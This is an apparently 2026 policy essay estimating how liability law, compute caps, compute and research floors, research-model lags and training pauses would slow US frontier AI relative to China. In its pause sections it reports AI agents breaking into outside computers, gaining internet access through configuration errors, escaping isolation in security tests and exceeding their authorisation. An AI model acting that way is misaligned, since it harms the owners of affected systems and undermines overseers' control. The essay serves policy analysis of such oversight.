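Studies of medical implants can't show how AI developers would respond to the risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage, because no implant could cause that much. Safety regulation also keeps some dangerous medical devices from being sold, so no one can sue over them. And patent counts are a poor measure of how capable a technology has become.

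### Open-weight developers

The parallel with DuPont is closest for open-weight developers. They supply a model that others can build into almost any product, earn little or nothing from most of its uses, and can't see how it is used. A developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a safeguard or raise its prices to cover claims. Once the weights are public, a user can train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies.

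In Galasso and Luo's model of the implant market, a supplier leaves when the expected liability on each unit exceeds the most that any buyer would pay. An open-weight developer charges nothing for a download, so only indirect benefits, such as recruits, publicity and cloud business, can offset the liability. If these were worth $15 million a year and expected liability were $20 million, the developer would do better to keep its next model closed. It could instead make users promise to cover its losses, but that promise is worthless if the user is a start-up that goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

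Withdrawing open-weight models would hardly affect the American frontier, because most American frontier models are already closed. It would affect the researchers and companies that use American open-weight models, some of whom would switch to Chinese ones. An American victim who won a judgment against a Chinese developer might still struggle to collect the money. A strict rule for open-weight developers could therefore help Chinese companies win users in the US without bringing them closer to the frontier.

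Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by making the business that deploys a model, or the cloud company that hosts it, share the liability. These companies would then face the same liability whether the model came from California or Hangzhou. Lawmakers could also judge open-weight developers by what they knew at release and whether they had tested the model with its safeguards removed. A complete exemption for open-weight developers would keep more models available, but it would also protect developers whose mistakes nobody can correct after release.

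### SB 1047, Europe and current proposals

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard close to negligence. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies.

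Only the attorney general could sue over this duty, and could seek damages as well as penalties. The large penalties applied only to violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, which would have set the developer in the example back two days. The maximum for a later violation would have set it back about a week. The bill's requirements before training were more likely to cause delay than its penalties.

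SB 1047 was harder on open-weight developers. It held the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model unless someone else had spent more than $10 million and a large amount of compute on fine-tuning, but it required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. SB 53 creates no comparable liability for harm.

The European Union considered two liability laws for AI and kept the stricter one. The other, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would still have required victims to prove fault but would have made it easier to do so. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

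The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). It compensates individuals for injury and for damage to their property or data, but it does not compensate companies for lost business, so a hospital that lost money in a cyberattack would have to use another law. It also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

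The main federal proposal for stronger liability in the US is the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025. According to *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026), the bill would apply the usual grounds of product liability, including defective design and failure to warn, to AI developers. Businesses that misuse an AI system could also be liable. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue in federal court.

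The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers state legislators a model bill that would treat frontier AI as a product. California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would instead limit when AI laboratories can be liable.

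### What a new rule would add

A new liability rule causes only the delay it adds to that from existing law. David Sacks thinks existing law is strong. In a post on 13 September 2026, quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he told the laboratories that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He offered this as a selfish reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and he opposes an approval process that would replace product liability.

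But product liability is hard to apply to a cyberattack because a criminal did the hacking, the victim may never have used the model, and much of the loss is financial, which American product liability often doesn't cover. Courts also haven't decided whether a model counts as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in which the judge let design-defect claims proceed without resolving that question, and the parties later settled. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence.

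Sacks also argues that customers already punish unreliable models. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) similarly argues that, for products in general, liability may add little to a firm's reasons for making a safe product if the firm would lose sales after an accident. This is persuasive when a chatbot gives its users bad advice, but less so when a model helps a customer harm a stranger, because the stranger isn't a customer who can leave. A new liability rule would therefore add most where the people harmed are not customers.

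Suppose a clear strict-liability law raised the chance that a developer would have to pay for such harm from 30% to 80%. Given a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage, the expected yearly payout would rise from $3 million to $8 million. The extra $5 million would delay the developer in the example by less than three hours. For a catastrophe costing $100 billion with the same yearly chance, the extra delay would be about 12 days. The law might even save some time, because companies could plan for a known rule instead of asking lawyers to predict court rulings.

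Sacks prefers liability to approval, but the US might need both. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports making AI companies pay for harm but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Liability is weakest where the damage would exceed the developer's wealth, and a cap or an exemption would weaken it further. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the shortfall, but the developer might find no insurer for the largest risks, and lawmakers would then have to decide whether it could release the model anyway.

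## Limits on computing power

A limit on compute acts directly on something a developer needs, whereas liability slows a developer only if the threat of a lawsuit changes its behaviour. The delay depends mainly on whether the limit is a threshold or a cap. A threshold only attaches duties to large training runs, as the state laws do above 10^26 operations, while a cap forbids such runs.

A threshold causes no more delay than the duties that come with it, unless developers shrink their training runs to stay below it, which they would have little reason to do. A developer that trained with 10^26 operations instead of 2 × 10^26 would halve its training compute, a delay of 5.2 months if compute grows fivefold a year. That would spare it paperwork that causes a delay of between ten hours and four days a year, even on the high estimate used earlier.

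The delay from a cap depends on whether the cap rises over time. In the earlier example, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, fivefold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms. If the government freezes runs at their present size, only the threefold growth remains. Progress then continues at ln(3)/ln(15), or 41%, of its former rate, and each year developers fall another 7.1 months behind where they would have been without the cap. If the cap triples every year, they fall another 2.3 months behind each year. Both figures assume that the cap doesn't slow the search for better algorithms.

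### Capping runs and capping hardware

A cap on the size of training runs stops developers from training the largest systems as soon as it takes effect, but it lets them keep all their chips. A company running 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at half their theoretical speed could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under six hours. If runs were capped at that size, the company could do four a day and use each one to test a new method. Its best models would stop getting bigger, but its researchers could keep improving the algorithms.

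A hardware cap limits how many chips a developer may own or connect. A strict one also works as a cap on training runs, because sixteen H100s at half speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. It restricts everything else the chips do, too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that laboratories use to train models, run experiments and run AI systems that help with research, and treats a shortage of any of the three as a possible bottleneck. A hardware cap limits all three, while a cap on training runs mainly limits the first.

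Regulators could also limit the total number of operations a developer uses in a period, for example 10^21 a month. Unlike a cap on single runs, this would prevent the developer from replacing one huge run with thousands of small ones.

### How much compute past innovations needed

The best evidence on whether researchers can improve algorithms under a cap on computing power comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. Both are open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

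Many innovations needed very little computing power. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

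Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress."

The count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work showing that an innovation still helped in larger models. It also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may need more compute. But researchers under a cap would have used their chips more carefully, stopping unpromising experiments early and running the rest for longer.

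A low cap may also harm research more in future than it would have in the past. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

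### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

Half the innovations don't necessarily produce half the progress, because some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much extra compute the models needed. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

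They found much of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. An LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced, needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 operations, they estimated that the switch to transformers made training about 350 times as compute-efficient, and that all the innovations together made it 3,360 times as efficient. At 10^16 operations, the same innovations together made it only about 20 times as efficient.

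Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress." Developers under a cap would miss any benefit that appears only in larger runs. They might also discard a method that looks useless in a small experiment but would have helped in a large one.

This conflicts with Barnett's conclusion less than it seems to. The transformer was by far the most valuable innovation in the reconstruction, and its inventors could have developed it under either of the caps he considered. Developers needed much more compute to get its full benefit than the inventors needed to find it. A cap of 10^24 operations is also well above the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate, so developers would keep the whole 350-fold gain.

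A high cap would mainly restrict future development. In the reconstruction, changes other than the switch to transformers improved algorithms about tenfold, with most of that improvement coming in the six years after the transformer appeared. If algorithms improved only tenfold every six years under a frozen cap, developers would fall 10.3 months further behind each year, instead of the 7.1 months calculated above. Another invention as important as the transformer would reduce the loss.

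Both figures are uncertain. The largest models in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the study stops in 2023, so it excludes reasoning models. One estimate equates the benefit of reasoning models to ten times more pre-training compute. That change alone may have contributed as much as the previous six years of smaller ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark results, had too little data to test whether progress is faster at larger scales.

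The effect of a cap also depends on whether laboratories can replace compute with researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and its main estimate is that they can do so easily. But it adds that compute could still limit them if progress depends on experiments at the scale of frontier models. I expect a cap to slow algorithmic research somewhat, and a strict hardware cap to slow it more, but neither to stop it.

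### The proposal for a cap of 10^24 operations

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI until it can be made safe. He is also one of the researchers behind the most detailed proposal for a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

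The cap is a hundred times lower than the threshold in the American state laws and ten times lower than the level at which the European Union requires developers to assess their models' risks. Even some models that were not at the frontier in 2025 used more computing power than the cap allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so the cap would prevent anyone from training either model again from scratch in the same way.

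People could keep using existing models, and developers could train them further with at most 10^23 operations at a time. This limit would rule out the large reinforcement-learning runs that now take up much of a frontier developer's compute. An American company could keep the model it had when the agreement began and make modest changes to it, but would have to start its next model from a much smaller training run.

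How long the cap would halt progress in the most advanced models depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the best existing model took 10^26 operations to train, a new model under the cap would need algorithms a hundred times more efficient to match it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts past efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table converts these rates into waiting times.

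| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time until a run of 10^24 operations matches one of 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every six years | 12 years |
| 2x a year | 6.6 years |
| 3x a year | 4.2 years |
| 6x a year | 2.6 years |
| 60x a year | 1.1 years |

Even the shortest of these times is longer than a seven-month lead. Developers could shorten the wait by getting more out of their existing models, for instance by letting them reason for longer or training smaller models on their answers. The wait could also be longer if the cap made algorithmic research harder.

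A fixed cap would eventually fail, though, because better algorithms would let developers build systems under it that are more capable than today's. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and would eventually face models that someone could train on a single consumer chip. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, and to restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to an approved list of methods. If this worked, frontier AI could stop advancing for decades, which they say may be necessary.

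Enforcement could add to the delay. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, on site, each run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Either side could refuse, so a developer might wait indefinitely to start a run that the cap allows. Any group of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, so a company couldn't avoid the inspectors by building a small private cluster.

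The proposal concedes that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. But the agreement would also bind China, so the China argument's second premise, that China doesn't slow down too, would be false as long as both countries complied. The argument would be much stronger if the United States adopted the same cap alone. According to the proposal, governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement.

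### Compute floors

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that at least 70% of compute go to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. It modelled both minimums as starting when AI could fully automate coding.

The floors would require Anthropic to roughly double the share of its compute spending that goes to serving paying customers, which Gan calculates from the company's accounts was at most 27–38% in 2026. They would leave 5% for capability research, compared with 50% in Gan's scenario.

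Research speed depends on compute raised to the power of one half, so a tenfold cut in research compute divides research speed by √10, or 3.16. If compute quadruples every year, research speed doubles every year, and the total research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Without the cut, this quantity reaches 1.83 at the end of the 18-month scenario. With the cut, it must reach 1.83 × 3.16, or 5.78, for the laboratory to complete the same research. The laboratory therefore finishes in month 33.1, a delay of about 15 months.

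The delay would reach seven months after about a year, which would use up the whole lead if China didn't slow down at all. It would reach 12 months after just under two years. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes a maximum delay of 12 months and finds that capability research could fall to 7.7% of compute without exceeding it.

The 15-month estimate depends on several guesses. If the exponent is 0.3, the delay is 11 months, and if it is 0.7, the delay is 17 months. The delay is also about 17 months if research starts with 66% of compute, the share estimated from Anthropic's accounts, instead of 50%. The largest uncertainty may be how much the safety research helps capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that it helps as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. Under that assumption, the effective research share is 10% and the delay falls to about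 10 months.

The publication requirement is meant to keep this spillover small. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but they could more easily check that a company had published its code and results. A company that used the reserved chips to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor, presumably including Chinese ones. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities.

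A government could get more safety research with far less delay if it set a minimum share of compute for safety research but not for customers. In Gan's scenario, raising safety research from 5% to 20% of compute would delay the end of the period by two months if all the extra compute came from capability research, and not at all if it came from customers. Most of the 15-month delay therefore comes from the small share left for capability research.

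The customer floor also has loopholes that could shorten the delay. A company could sell a friendly firm access to its AI, and the firm could use it to generate training data and sell the data back. AI Futures Project proposes barring developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and giving auditors extensive access to check. A developer could also restore its research compute while still complying by expanding its stock of chips tenfold, because the floor limits only the share that goes to research. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about 20 months, or less if serving more customers brought in enough money to buy chips faster.

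### Research with older models

AI Futures Project's other main option bars companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training, but does not limit compute. How much this slows progress depends on how much better the newest model is at research than earlier models.

One can estimate the delay by putting the older model's productivity into the research-speed equation. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, the best model at the end of the scenario makes research ten times as fast as the best model at the start does. Under that assumption, a nine-month lag delays the scenario's end by about seven and a half months. Gan finds that a one-year delay would require a 21-month lag.

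The table compares this with the floors at three points in the scenario. Capability is halfway between its starting and final levels in month 15.

| Milestone reached at full speed in | Delay with 5% for research | Delay with an effective 10% | Delay with a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 10.9 months | 7.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Month 15 | 14.1 months | 9.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Month 18 | 15.1 months | 10.2 months | 7.6 months |

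Floors cause most of their delay early. By the time capability is halfway to its final level, the laboratory with a 5% research share is already 14 months late, and it falls only one more month behind after that. The lag causes little delay at first, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when progress is slow, but much more later, when models improve quickly. The second half of the capability range takes three months at full speed, four with a 5% research share and six with the lag.

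AI Futures Project's own projections show the same pattern, though they use a different forecasting model and the median assumptions of two of its researchers. In these projections, progress is faster under the lag than under the floors at low levels of capability and slower at high levels. The group considers extra time most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greatest and AI can do more of the safety research. By this standard, the time gained from a lag is more valuable than the time gained from a floor, and a lag uses up less of the lead.

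A lag would also slow progress little if AI turned out not to speed up research much, because researchers would lose little by using an older model. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose a lag than a floor. But the delay would shrink if developers could call their work something other than AI research. An engineer might use the newest model to write ordinary software that also speeds up training, and auditors would have to decide whether that was allowed. Exemptions for safety research would make these decisions harder, so AI Futures Project suggests removing them if companies begin to exploit them.

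## Pauses

The simplest way to pause all of a country's frontier developers is to raise the customer floor from 70% to 100%, which AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do with almost no preparation. Some progress would continue. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and developers might stockpile AI-generated training data to use after the pause.

Other pauses are narrower in scope. A company can stop using one training method, or stop all work on its strongest models, while its competitors carry on. A government can stop every developer in its country, and several governments can agree to stop developers everywhere. How much of its lead the United States loses depends on the pause's scope. If the leading American company stops for a month and another American company is two weeks behind it, the American frontier is delayed by only about two weeks. A month-long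 national pause can shorten the lead by the whole month, minus any part of the delay that China shares. If every country pauses, the lead stays about the same.

Pauses also differ in how they end. A pause with a fixed date lets companies and investors plan, but it may run out before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it. Other pauses last until developers meet a condition, such as passing a security test. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers this approach. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. But nobody knows in advance how much of the lead such a pause will use up. An international pause may last until governments replace or leave their agreement. Finke observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026)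 that most proposals foresee such an end, because permanent limits would give up too many of AI's benefits.

### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

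No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government ordered one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July, and Google announced its first Gemini models in December. Governments became more interested in testing, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November.

The letter therefore produced no evidence of how much a pause slows AI progress. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. A ban on training larger models delays a company little if it has no plans to train one.

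### OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026

Three years later, companies did stop some of their training after their models broke into other people's computers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

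On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted this run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The hold on the largest run therefore lasted at least ten days and, since the attack happened in July, less than two months.

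Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). But this figure counts small and large experiments equally, and researchers who couldn't start large runs may have done more small ones instead.

The delay is hard to estimate from outside. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute, as in the liability example, spends $15 million in about 13 hours. At fivefold growth, the lost-compute formula gives a delay of about eight hours. This excludes the halted training, which probably caused a much longer delay.

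OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, came on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 chips. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but does not say for how many days.

### Anthropic's halt

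Anthropic's pauses were narrower. On 30 July, the company reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds that the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test.

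Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks, it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained on hold. The pause did not cover training in lower-risk environments.

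Suspending the evaluations probably caused the smaller delay. In *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the pause in training may have set Anthropic back much more. The length of that delay depends on how easily Anthropic could rearrange its work. It may have lost very little time if it could train a model on safer tasks first and return to the risky ones later, but any later stages that needed skills taught in the risky environments had to wait.

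Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed the pauses. Mowshowitz is fairly sure the model had finished training well before then and had spent the previous few weeks in pre-release checks.

Both companies have also prepared for much shorter pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts staff when a model appears to have broken a critical security rule. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic has built a similar tool, according to Fortune (2026). If one false alarm a week stopped a large training run for two hours, the run would lose 1.2% of its time, or just over four days a year.

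### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader because it covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models, which researchers had used to help with their work.

OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company still used AI agents for security tests, in which teams of agents tried to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one flaw was in Brotli,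 a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before it restarted training.

Late in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release doesn't stop training. News reports of the restart on 1 October gave no new release date for the model.

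In the earlier examples, a company whose release was held up could still use the model for research. That may be harder with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authority is also risky to use for research. If OpenAI restricted it internally too, the decision slowed the company's research as well as delaying public access.

### Why staying on trend doesn't prove a pause was free

A model released just after a pause mostly reflects work done before it, so GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are weak evidence that the summer's pauses caused no delay. OpenAI says the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so any delay to them would appear in a later release. Even that delay would be hard to attribute to the pause, because OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and either decision could make a successor late.

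As with SB 53, progress might also have been faster without the pause. Suppose the best American score on Epoch's index had been rising by 15 points a year, but more compute and better AI assistants would have increased that to 17 points a year without the pause. After six months, a developer that had paused could be on the old trend and still be one point below where it would have been, a delay of about three weeks at 17 points a year.

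A national trend can also hide one company's delay. If OpenAI stops for two weeks and Anthropic releases the best model that month, the American frontier may not slow at all, even though OpenAI has lost time. The national figure matters more for the China argument, but it can't show what would happen if every American developer stopped at once.

### Why a six-month pause can cost less than six months

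A pause can delay a distant milestone by less than its own length, because developers keep acquiring chips while they wait. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the fourfold yearly growth in compute doubles research speed every year. Suppose the laboratory stops all capability research for the first six months and then returns to its usual share of compute:

1. At full speed, the laboratory would accumulate 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research capacity in 18 months.
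2. The pause costs it the first six months' worth, which is 2^(6/12) − 1 = 0.41 units.
3. To make up the loss, it has to continue until 2^(t/12) reaches 2^(18/12) + 0.41, or 3.24.
4. It gets there in month 20.4, which is 2.4 months late.

The first six months make up a third of the schedule but less than a quarter of the research capacity, because chips are scarcest then. When the laboratory resumes, it has twice as much compute as it had at the start. Better models also speed up research in the scenario, but this doesn't change the length of the delay, because the laboratory gets the same help at each level of capability whenever it reaches that level.

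Earlier milestones slip by more, and a later pause leaves less time to catch up:

| Milestone due at full speed in | Delay from a six-month pause at the start | Delay from a six-month pause in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 6.0 months | None |
| Month 6 | 4.4 months | None |
| Month 12 | 3.3 months | 6.0 months |
| Month 15 | 2.8 months | 5.2 months |
| Month 18 | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |

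The figures for months 0 and 12 apply to capabilities that the laboratory was just about to reach when it stopped. These figures matter for the US lead because China could draw level before the US has caught up with its old schedule. If China didn't slow down at all, a six-month pause at the start would cut a seven-month lead to one month, and the lead would recover to 4.6 months by the end of the scenario. The final delay of 2.4 months therefore understates how much of its lead the US would temporarily lose.

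By the same calculation, pausing all capability research for two weeks at the start of the scenario would delay its end by five days, and pausing it for 11 days would delay its end by about four. OpenAI's halts stopped only some capability research. They also came before the start of the scenario, which is when AI can fully automate coding. AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

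### When a pause costs more

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that companies keep buying chips at their usual rate during the pause. If their compute stopped growing for those six months and then resumed growing at its old rate, they would have no extra chips to catch up with, and every milestone would be six months late.

A lasting loss of investment would lengthen the delay. If compute grows only threefold a year instead of fourfold from the start of the pause, the final milestone arrives 4.2 months late instead of 2.4. If compute only doubles each year, the delay is 7.7 months, which is longer than the pause.

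Investors might keep funding AI development through a pause, or they might cut back. Developers have already committed to buying much of their compute years ahead, and if they could still sell access to existing models, they would earn revenue from chips they had used for research. But investors put in money mainly because they expect better models. They might hardly worry about a six-month pause with a definite end, but they might well build fewer data centres if governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

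A pause could also drive researchers away. If research was 10% slower after the pause because some had left, the six-month pause would delay the final milestone by 3.4 months. The country would keep the skills of researchers who moved to another American company, but a national pause would leave them fewer places to go. But a company's willingness to pause may also give some employees a reason to stay. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left when Axios reported on the company's August pause.

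Growing compute can't keep the delay from a long pause short either, because a laboratory can't reach the final milestone until it resumes work. In the 18-month scenario, catching up can never save more than 18 months, so a pause with no time limit could cause an unlimited delay. Even if companies kept quadrupling their compute throughout the pause, which is clearly unrealistic, a two-year pause would delay the final milestone by 12.5 months and a ten-year pause by eight and a half years.

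Catching up quickly may also defeat the purpose of the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of capabilities work by an international agreement could cause very fast progress if the agreement broke down. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting or destroying the spare chips, but then the pause would delay progress by closer to its full length, or more.

### Amodei's case for a year or two

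Amodei made the best-known recent case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slower gains in capability could give researchers a year or two for safety work. They would use the time to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, to understand what happens inside the models, and to test them. Amodei believes this work is far more productive than it was a few years ago because today's models can help with it.

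According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei wants training and technical progress to continue at a pace that lets safeguards keep up, rather than halt. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and governments, including authoritarian ones, would eventually coordinate worldwide.

A year or two is longer than most estimates of the lead, and Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. His proposal therefore depends on a longer lead, a slowdown that China shares, or an agreement with China. He hopes to lengthen the lead over the next three to five years by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of models. Slowing down gradually would give these measures time to work.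 At 80% of its former speed, the US would take almost three years to use up a seven-month lead, even if China didn't slow down.

President Trump objects that the US must not risk its lead. A less political objection is that nobody knows how much a year-long pause would improve safety. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3% of the later risk, but he derives this figure from AI Futures Project's judgments. If safety research achieves much less, the US might use up its lead and still have models it can't control.

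### Would China need a year to catch up?

AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up could take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers can now learn from new US advances. If those advances stopped, the developers would have less and less left to copy as they approached the frontier, and would have to make more of the remaining progress themselves.

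Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation. The follower makes some progress through its own research, and each month it also closes a fixed share of the gap by learning from the leader. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, then

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the amount of progress from learning divided by the amount from the follower's own research. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, u has to be about 3.9, which means that 80% of the follower's progress comes from learning. The follower would then cover just over two thirds of the gap in the first six months and need another six for the rest.

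The estimate of a year therefore depends on how much of China's progress is assumed to come from following the US. A seven-month lead would last 9.7 months after a halt if that share were half, and seven months if it were zero. A four-month lead would last a year only if the share were 94%. Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project and calculated the share that would make them consistent, but he didn't measure any of these shares.

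How quickly China could catch up also depends on its own compute. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. A surge in Chinese chip production could therefore shorten the available time even if the measured lead stayed the same.

The US also couldn't safely use the whole year. AI Futures Project expects the US to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, but American officials would first have to notice that China was close, perhaps from models that no outsider had tested. If that took three months, and getting American laboratories back to full speed took another, officials would have to start looking for evidence by month eight. Even if the laboratories restarted just in time, the US would have almost no lead left.

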